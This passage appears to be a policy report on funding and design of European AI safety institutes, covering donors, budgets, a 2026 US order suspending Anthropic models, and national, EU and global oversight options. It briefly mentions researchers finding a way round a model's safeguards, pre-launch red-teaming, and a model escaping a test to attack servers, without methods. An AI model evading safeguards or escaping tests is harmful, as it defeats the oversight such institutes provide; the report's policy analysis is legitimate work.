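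The recommenders work in three tracks, named Main, Fairness and Freedom, and a grant can depend on very few people. The Freedom Track had three members, one of them anonymous. It recommended $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000 in 2025, and the Main Track recommended nothing. The Freedom Track also recommended $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS, the Prague research group.

The table gives the fund's recommendations for seven European groups. Langsikt is a Norwegian think tank, Pour Demain a Swiss one, and Legal Safety Lab a Dutch foundation.

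| Organisation | 2024 round | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | $48,000 | – | $198,000 |
| SaferAI | $95,000 | $311,000 | – |
| ACS | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,580,000 |
| Legal Safety Lab | $29,000 | $101,000 | $771,000 |
| Langsikt | $199,000 | – | – |
| Pour Demain | $70,000 | – | – |
| PauseAI Deutschland | – | – | $38,000 |

Some of this money comes as matching pledges, which the fund has offered since 2025 and pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. These pledges make up $53,000 of CeSIA's 2026 total and $111,000 of SaferAI's 2025 total. Applicants who accept a pledge in place of an ordinary grant improve their chances, because the software counts the outside money as a benefit.

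Neither French centre appears in all three rounds. An organisation may not have applied in a given year, but a centre that hires someone after one good round cannot count on the next. In 2026, the fund published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months after the main round closed on 22 April. Applicants can get smaller "speculation grants" sooner, from about 40 people who each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. CeSIA had received $20,000 this way before the 2024 round ended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

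For the fund, these are small sums. CeSIA's share of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round was about 0.3%.

### Longview, AISTOF and Effektiv Spenden

CeSIA thanked several other donors when it launched, but did not say how much each had given.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises rich donors and manages some funds of its own. Its staff usually look for grantees instead of waiting for applications. Manifund reports that Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025 across all its causes. Longview does not publish how much it gave CeSIA.

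The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps quickly. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and runs it almost alone. It has no open application process. The fund states in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* that it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. Only 46 of the projects, worth $4.6 million, appear on its Manifund account, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the rest went to Europe.

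Effektiv Spenden is a German organisation that recommends charities to the public and passes donations on to them. It is the only one of CeSIA's named private donors that raises its money mainly from ordinary donors.

CeSIA also mentioned "a recently established Swedish foundation" without naming it. The description would fit the Swedish arm of the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and supports work on AI governance in Europe. Neither CeSIA nor Astralis has confirmed this.

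### Coefficient Giving and Manifund

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Staff find most grantees through their own research, but it also has open calls for training programmes, events and local groups.

Little of this money has gone directly to the national groups. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $22,450 for AI Safety Hungary, but more reaches the groups through intermediaries. It gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants quickly. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, an average of about $7,200, including $4,800 for AI Safety Poland. BlueDot has other donors, so nobody can trace the Polish grant to Coefficient,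 but AI Safety Poland would probably find it harder to get money if Coefficient lost interest in training.

Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who choose projects on their own judgement and usually explain their choices in public. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and $5.1 million in all. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, they made 146 grants totalling $2 million, an average of just under $14,000. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave Safe AI Germany $5,000. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor, provided most of the money for CeSIA's textbook.

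A small group can get money from a regrantor without a long application or a reputation among large donors. But a grant of a few thousand dollars pays for a website and some events, not a director's salary.

### Public and domestic money

Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education and exchange, is the only public programme among CeSIA's named funders. It paid for some of the ML4Good camps, which fit the programme because they bring young people together to learn, but it does not fund CeSIA's policy work. None of the private donors CeSIA names is French, though CeSIA also received smaller gifts that it did not list.

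Germany now has a large domestic donor, the Global Technology Risk Foundation, which the technology investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded in Berlin in 2023. In September 2026 Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages and should hear back within 21 days. Grantees have included Safe AI Germany and KIRA, the Berlin think tank that lobbied for the German institute. The foundation supplied at least 61% of KIRA's donations in 2025, so German money paid for most of its campaign.

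The new fund accepts applicants from any country, so German groups will have to compete with foreign ones for its money. Even so, it makes Germany the only continental country where a national group could plausibly raise most of its budget at home.

### The European AI & Society Fund

A different set of donors supports groups that work on the harm AI does to people now. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund had 17 funding partners and supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. More than half of these organisations work on social or environmental justice, according to the fund's *Annual report 2025*.

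The European AI & Society Fund's grantees take companies and governments to court, write guides for policymakers and expose harm to marginalised communities. In January 2026 the fund awarded one of them, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, €105,000 over two years to extend its users' rights work to cover AI (*Grantee Database*). The fund also renewed its support for 14 groups for two years, at an average of about €64,000 a year each (*€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*). *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone* reports that the fund has raised more than half of a further €10 million, partly to help workers challenge abusive practices and to contest government surveillance.

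These grants are no bigger than those of the AI safety donors, but they last longer than one annual round. They also go to a different kind of group. A lawyer who wants to challenge a welfare office's software would apply for one of these grants, while Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk in its call for new AI safety organisations. This split in funding reinforces the division between AI ethics and AI safety. In 2024 CeSIA's Manifund page described the two fields as "somewhat divided" and warned that French debate might become polarised.

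The two sides overlap a little. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through its Fairness Track, recommended $142,000 for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends civil society groups.

### Budgets side by side

The table below shows annual budgets and staff. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | £66 million (2026) | Over 250, more than 100 of them technical (2026) |
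| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in set-up funding, not annual (2024) | 36 in the evaluation unit (2026) |
| INESIA, France | – | –, on members' payrolls |
| AISI Deutschland | – | –, on two agencies' payrolls |
| AESIA, Spain | – | 35 (February 2026) |
| CeSIA | $338,000, planned (2024–25) | 7 (2026) |
| SaferAI | – | – |
| KIRA | €170,001 to €180,000 in donations (2025) | 2.25 full-time posts on lobbying (2025) |
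| AI Safety Hungary | – | About 2 full-time posts, shared with EA Hungary (2024) |
| AI Safety Poland | –, one grant of $4,800 | No paid staff (spring 2026) |
| ENAIS | – | Part-time director, 20 to 25 hours a week (advertised 2025) |

The sums for state institutes are far larger than those for nonprofits. Bitkom wants €75 million a year for the German institute, which is 222 times CeSIA's planned first-year budget, even counting each of CeSIA's dollars as a euro. Bitkom's figures for the British institute come to about €300,000 per employee, including computing and research grants. CeSIA planned to spend roughly that much in total on six full-time posts, an office, events and research.

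CeSIA's salaries averaged about $35,000 per post, and a single $52,000 budget line had to cover the office, equipment, travel and computing. A centre with that budget can test safeguards, as CeSIA did with BELLS, but it cannot run large evaluations of frontier models or compete with laboratories for experienced engineers. When CeSIA published the plan, it had raised $150,000, less than half of the total.

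Policy work needs much less money. KIRA spent roughly €117,000 on lobbying for all its causes in 2025. If its campaign made an institute with €75 million a year one percentage point more likely, the expected gain in public spending would be €750,000 for each year the institute ran. This calculation is generous to KIRA, because the government has not promised €75 million and the Mythos model did more than KIRA to hasten the decision. But it shows why donors find policy work attractive and why someone who disagrees with them might object.

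### Donor influence

The donors are less independent of each other than they look. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient and now pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving. In 2024 Tallinn gave $1.2 million to Longview and $90,000 to Manifund through that fund. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also makes speculation grants for the fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. A nonprofit with grants from four of these sources could lose several of them at once if a few people changed their minds.

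The same circle of donors pays for some of the outside advice to governments. Astralis funds the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, which published Pralle and colleagues' analysis of the German institute. The Future Society, where Toni Llorente works, was to get $336,000 from the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and up to $469,000 from the 2026 round. The advisers' views differ, as Llorente's doubts about the Spanish plan show. Still, an official who consults several of these organisations may be hearing from people the same donors selected for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

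The donors have their own policy preferences. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, and off-switches. A French minister who dislikes CeSIA's campaign for red lines could fairly point out that foreign donors with similar aims help fund it.

There are good replies to the concern about foreign influence. Tallinn is a citizen of an EU country, and CeSIA's 2026 recommendation was for a grant from Tallinn's money alone. The fund describes its grants to CeSIA, SaferAI and ACS as "general support", so they are not payment for a particular campaign. Bitkom asked for almost the same German institute as KIRA did, so it is hard to call the idea a foreign import. Government funding also has a drawback, because a nonprofit that depended on grants from a ministry would find it harder to criticise the minister.

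Some donors have adopted rules to stay independent of the AI industry. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default it would donate its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it would not profit from the policies it supports. These rules prevent one kind of conflict of interest but do not make the donors' opinions more varied.

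A donor rarely has to tell grantees what to think, because it can choose people who already agree with it. It can also react to what they say later. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation for an individual researcher over public statements it found objectionable. The company that runs its grant process has said it does not want to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A campaigning group with one main donor might soften legitimate criticism if it were unsure what the donor would object to.

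Publishing the amounts would answer part of the charge. KIRA already has to publish them in the German lobbying register. CeSIA names its main donors without the amounts, and neither Longview nor AISTOF publishes a full list of grants. If a national nonprofit published each donor's share of its income, a minister could judge how much weight to give its advice, and the nonprofit could see how badly it needed another donor.

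## The case for national bodies and the case against

Whoever pays for them, national institutes need experts and money that Europe could also use in Brussels or in an international agency. Most people in this debate want bodies at more than one level, but they disagree about who should test the most capable models and how much testing can achieve while the United States and China have not agreed to anything.

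### National security and the law

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the states' competences in this area unaffected and exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it believes that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A German intelligence report on how a foreign service uses AI might therefore never reach the AI Office. The police and armed forces that a government would need in an emergency are also national.

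KIRA based its case for a German institute on this division of powers. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, which KIRA sent to the Chancellery and three ministries, Fox and Leicht (2025) argue that the AI Office has no mandate to advise a government on national security.

The treaties give each state a responsibility, but they do not require it to found an institute. The Dutch government relied on its intelligence services and its counterterrorism coordinator, which have the mandate and access to secret information, but their reassuring 2024 judgement about AI acting by itself was in doubt within two years. Intelligence officers can assess what hostile states intend, but they need somebody who tests models to tell them what the models can do. An institute could do this testing, or in a small country a technical unit inside the services could.

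### A government's own picture of the models

Without its own experts, Germany would depend on countries such as the United States and Britain to share their institutes' findings in time. Fox and Leicht say this may be unrealistic to expect, especially where the findings concern those countries' own interests. They add that foreign agencies will share sensitive information only if someone in Berlin can judge it and act on it.

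Events in spring 2026 partly support them. Germany, unlike Britain, had no part in the release of Claude Mythos and so had no inside knowledge of the model. But the British testers published an evaluation of its hacking abilities, which Bitkom cites as its evidence that Germany needs an institute. Germans could therefore learn what Mythos could do in general, but not whether it would get into the software that German banks use, since the British had no reason to study that.

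A government that only wants to understand other people's findings needs far fewer staff than one that wants to produce its own. A dozen specialists could read foreign evaluations and brief ministers. They would do this better if they also ran some tests, because test results depend on details such as the wording of the prompts.

Fox and Leicht also want Germany to have a seat in the network. France joined before it founded INESIA, so a country does not strictly need an institute to enter. An institute matters more for what a member can contribute, such as France's cybersecurity prompts.

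Even a country with a strong institute and close ties to Washington can be left out. In 2025 Fox and Leicht warned that Germany could not count on being included in an American proposal for an AI coalition of the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain belongs to that alliance, yet in September 2026 it had to do without Anthropic's newest model.

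### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

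The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

The order rested on a new legal basis. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had held for years that using software remotely is not an export, but now treated access to a model as one. The department also invoked a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

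On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said it could now supply American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. In the same weeks, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released its new model only to partners the administration had approved.

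The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* concluded, as many Europeans did, that access to the best AI may now depend on a decision in the White House. This gives European governments a strong reason to worry, but a weaker reason to found testing institutes. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the order made no exception for its staff. What the British had learned before the cut-off did put them in a position to judge whether the American alarm made sense, while most European governments had to choose between the word of the US government and the word of the company.

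An institute might do more if it could negotiate lasting access. Three days before the order, Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, called national institutes the best way for European governments to get reliable access to frontier models, because the institutes' staff deal with the companies directly and understand the technology. Grimm proposed that American companies install their models on isolated computers inside European countries, and compared the arrangement to Britain's Trident nuclear missiles, which Britain controls but which need American maintenance.

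The US government could not switch off a model running on such a computer by sending a letter. But the model would need frequent updates, and a government that claims the right to license remote access would surely claim the right to license a complete copy. The order gave Europeans a stronger reason to pursue Grimm's plan but also made the plan harder to carry out.

The nuclear comparison can also be used against testing institutes. The Straits Times' commentary notes that the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology. A European country that only tests American models has no equivalent technology. Building a comparable model would cost far more than an institute, which is one reason some people look to the EU.

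### The case for a European body

The AI Office already has the legal powers that the national institutes lack, and it can use them on companies that a small institute would struggle to reach. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in October that the Office had sent questions about safety and security to about ten companies, and that its requests had reached OpenAI, Anthropic and developers in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. No national institute on the continent has announced an arrangement with a Chinese developer.

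Virkkunen also said that the models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that the work needed very talented people and enough time. Such people are scarce, and Agence Europe reported before the enforcement powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If Germany, France and Spain each recruit a team, they may hire some of the people the Commission needs to use its powers.

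In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would support a new European evaluation capacity in 2027 because, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most leading outside testers of unreleased models are based outside the EU. The plan addresses the problem of access to models better than relying on companies' goodwill does. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to having independent evaluators examine their most advanced models, and must give the AI Office any resulting reports, so a European evaluator would sell them a service they need. However, the companies could still choose an American or British evaluator, and an evaluator that depends on its customers for access has a reason to be lenient with them.

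The plan also responds to events like those in June. The Commission intends to write guidance on how companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, including what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws that access. The guidance will not create new duties for companies. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing, which would give the 27 governments more bargaining power than any one of them has alone.

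The two main objections to concentrating the work in Brussels are that the treaties limit the EU's role in national security and that the EU is an awkward employer for this kind of expert. Grimm praises some of the AI Office's staff but complains of rigid pay scales, months-long waits for appointments, and an effort to balance recruits by nationality. Britain can pay its testers more than other civil servants and can hire foreigners. Some of the EU's hiring problems may disappear if the new evaluation capacity is a separate organisation, but the Commission has not yet said what form it will take.

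The Commission wants the new capacity to draw on the evaluation skills emerging in the member states, and it does not present its plan as a substitute for national bodies.

### What 27 institutes would cost

The objection that national bodies would duplicate one another's work is the easiest to quantify. Bitkom wants €75 million a year for a German institute of roughly British size. If all 27 EU member states founded one, they would spend just over €2 billion a year and need about 2,700 technical experts, at the British figure of 100 each. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people.

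A small state could not justify the cost of its own institute. The German institute would cost each inhabitant about 90 cents a year, while one of the same size in Malta would cost about €130. Much of the money would pay for the same work 27 times, because a model's general ability to write malicious software is the same in every country. Developers would also have to trust 27 teams with models that are dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional institute would add a place from which a model or its secrets could leak.

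Nobody has proposed this, however, and the €75 million is only Bitkom's request. Supporters of national bodies can reply that a few countries could run full institutes while the others kept small teams to interpret results and deal with local cases. Toni Llorente's proposal that each institute specialise would reduce the overlap further.

The table gives rough costs for three arrangements, assuming a small team of ten people who each cost €300,000 a year. That cost per person includes computing and is inferred from Bitkom's figures for the British institute.

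| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A full institute in every member state | 27 × €75 million | €2,025 million |
| Three full institutes and 24 small teams | 3 × €75 million + 24 × €3 million | €297 million |
| One full institute and 26 small teams | €75 million + 26 × €3 million | €153 million |

The middle arrangement costs about a seventh as much as the first, and a federation of existing bodies looks cheaper still. INESIA needed no new building or legal entity. The EU has used a similar design for RAISE, its virtual institute for AI in science, which will work as a distributed network with €107 million from the EU's research programme, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That grant funds research cooperation and no safety tests, so it is a poor guide to what a network of evaluators would cost.

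A federation saves money partly by doing less. INESIA's members pay its staff, and after almost two years it has not publicly reported a test of a frontier model. Secure computers and highly paid testers would cost a federation about as much as they cost any other organisation. A federation does avoid paying for 27 sets of managers and buildings, and countries can share the expensive equipment.

Some duplication is also worth funding. When two teams test the same model independently and get different results, at least one of them learns something about its method. But Europe would need only two or three strong teams for this, not one in each of the EU's 27 member states.

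### Language and national politics

Ministers decide on budgets in national parliaments, and the people who persuade them have to know the country's parties, ministries and newspapers. KIRA published its proposal in a specialist briefing of the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* and compared the institute it wanted to SPRIND, a German agency that its readers knew. It also discussed which German legal form allows the best salaries, which an EU-wide campaign would probably not have done. CeSIA had a similar advantage with its French videos and poll.

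Persuasion has limits, since the German government acted only after Mythos alarmed it. But by then local campaigners had a plan ready, which was useful and cost little.

A national body's advantage in recruitment depends on whom it wants to hire. Small national groups find newcomers cheaply in their own language, though they have published little about where those people later work. Experienced testers, however, work in English and compare offers across countries. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, thinks nationality could still help. In Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI* (September 2026), he hinted at bringing back Germans who work abroad and said his ministry was already talking to leading researchers. A wish to come home may make up for part of a lower salary, but these researchers will also want to know how long the post will last,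 and in October the government could not yet tell them.

### The American institute's new mission

Governments can also change an institute's purpose. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund, the old mission was to help "define and advance the science of AI safety", and the new one was to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Wählisch warns that a new government can change an institute's research priorities, its relations with companies and its view of which risks deserve attention.

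CAISI still tests frontier models for national security risks, so researchers who cared about hacking or biological weapons may have noticed little difference, but those who worked on other risks had more reason to worry.

European institutes would face the same pressure to different degrees. INESIA exists through an arrangement between government offices, so a French government could redirect it without asking parliament. Spain's AESIA has a published statute, so a change would at least be visible. A German company would have articles of association, but the government would be its only shareholder and could give it instructions.

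The best argument for having several institutes is that if one government tells its scientists to ignore a risk, scientists elsewhere can still study it and publish. A single European or global body would be a more attractive target for a government or company that wanted to influence its findings, and if one succeeded, there might be nobody else with the expertise to notice.

Several institutes can still change in the same direction, however. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, four months before the Americans did, and the international network later did the same. Germany, by contrast, kept "safety" alongside "security" in its institute's name in 2026. So far, names and stated missions have changed more than the tests themselves, and it is too early to know whether the continental institutes would resist pressure over a particular finding.

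### The case for global bodies

Pathogens and malicious software cross borders easily, and a model that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Europe. Wildberger, who shares responsibility for the German institute with the interior minister, believes that only an agreement between the United States and China can solve the problem. He wants a world agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its own technical skills, and thinks the common interest is obvious because nobody wants humanity destroyed. Óscar López, the Spanish digital minister, has also called for an international agreement.

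Others took up the idea in autumn 2026. In September, alongside the UN General Assembly, 22 heads of state and government called for a global authority to supervise the most capable AI. The United States and China were not among them (t3n, *22 Staaten fordern globale KI-Behörde*, 2026), and Reich (2026) reported in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* that critics feared a sham solution. In November, according to Euronews' *UN-Generalsekretär Guterres drängt auf globalen KI-Sicherheitsrahmen binnen eines Jahres* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on a global safety framework within a year. CeSIA's call for red lines aims at a similar agreement.

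Lawyers see difficulties with modelling an AI agency on the IAEA. In Hahn's *Braucht KI eine internationale Aufsichtsbehörde?*, the law professor Philipp Hacker expects that such an agency would usually have no enforceable powers over companies and would depend on governments and firms to cooperate. Hacker would begin with a platform to coordinate the United States, China and the EU, and leave binding rules to them. Christian Djeffal, also a law professor, points out that much of the danger from AI arises indirectly, for example through weaknesses in other computer systems, so inspectors have no single dangerous mechanism to look for. Djeffal thinks the institution will have no real power unless the United States and China see some benefit in it.

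American officials have given little sign that they do. President Trump dismissed the September debate about AI risk as a conspiracy against the technology. His ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, offered cooperation but ruled out any regulation of American companies that would stop the United States from outpacing China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

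A government can bind developers without an agreement between the great powers. Washington's June order bound Anthropic within hours and needed nobody else's consent, and the AI Act binds foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. But one government cannot restrain a rival power's developers, or answer the objection that its own companies will fall behind if they alone slow down. A treaty would be most valuable for those two problems.

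The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that works on European policy, proposes a different kind of joint institution, a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. The laboratory would train its own models and do safety research, with its staff in one place and its computers at one to five sites. Member countries would control it through a board, and two expert boards would advise them. The first members would be EU and associated states, together with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

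Training a European model would reduce Europe's dependence more than a testing institute could, because no foreign government could withdraw it. It would also cost much more. CFG's *AI Preparedness* projects that the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars each by 2027 if they keep growing at the same rate. Two such runs would cost about as much as running a full institute in every member state for a year. Governments would also still need somebody to test the newest American and Chinese models, because a European model would not show what those can do.

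### National institutes as a step towards treaties

Governments can hardly agree to limit a dangerous ability unless they can measure it and check that others respect the limit. People who ultimately want a global body therefore include national institutes in their plans. Hacker and Djeffal both think the institutes could exchange information on incidents, test methods and countermeasures, and Djeffal adds that the follow-up to a report matters more than the report itself. CFG wants Europe to develop tools for checking an agreement, such as systems that track AI chips and computer logs that reveal tampering, and to offer to act as a trusted third party between rivals.

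In September 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models and on early warning, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). None of the partners she named is an AI power on the scale of the United States or China, but they could develop methods that those two countries might later accept.

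The international network has achieved less. Its members have agreed on how to run tests, but not on which results should stop a release. Scientists can prepare that decision, but governments would have to make it. Founding an institute may also give governments an excuse to delay if it looks like sufficient action.

### Whether institutes change anything

Wählisch doubts that an institute achieves much if it can neither compel a company nor rely on an authority to act on its findings. Anthropic's dispute with its government in June offers some support for this. The company defended Fable partly by saying that the British institute and others had attacked its safeguards before the launch. It reported that the safeguards were much stronger than earlier ones and that no tester had found a way to bypass them broadly, but it did not say which findings were British or what it had changed because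 of them. In September Wählisch complained that companies can cite government tests in this way.

As far as anyone has shown, the strongest government action against a model that year also involved no evaluation institute. A company raised the alarm, and the Commerce Department used export law. But the episode supports the case for competent state testers. If Anthropic's account is right, officials shut down a product available to hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw, without a proper comparison with other models. An institute with a formal role in the decision could have made that comparison first.

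Institutes seem to influence governments more than companies. Bitkom reports that other British ministries now regularly ask the AI Security Institute for advice, although it had reason to present the institute favourably because it was arguing for a German copy. Grimm credits the institute with a large part in publicising Mythos's hacking abilities. That publicity helped convince Germany's National Security Council, so the founding of a German institute may be one of the clearest effects of the British one so far.

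### Where the disagreement remains

Advocates of EU-level and national bodies disagree about whether Europe's supply of testers is fixed. If it is, every expert hired in Berlin is one fewer for the AI Office. The best evidence that it is not fixed comes from London, where, according to Bitkom, the institute's founders recruited researchers from leading AI companies within their first eleven weeks. They attracted people with good pay and quick decisions. CFG also lists hiring experts at close to industry salaries among its six most urgent measures. But Britain was almost alone in the market when it was hiring. Nobody knows whether a fourth or fifth European institute could do the same, and Germany's search for a technical team will be the first real test.

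Bitkom and the Commission also disagree about how Europeans will get access to the models. Bitkom relies on scientific reputation, while the Commission relies on the law and on companies' need for an evaluator. Britain's experience supports Bitkom's view in normal times, but it also shows how quickly an American decision can override reputation. The Commission's approach has no comparable record, because the AI Office has not publicly completed an evaluation under the Act. Its legal power will be tested when it first demands access to a model from an unwilling company.

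Supporters of a treaty disagree about timing. Some would found institutes now and negotiate later with better measurements, while others fear that several years of measuring would leave the United States and China further ahead and less willing to sign. There is hardly any evidence for either view, since the oldest institute is only three years old and no binding agreement on frontier models exists. Under Guterres's one-year deadline, governments would face the question by the end of 2027.
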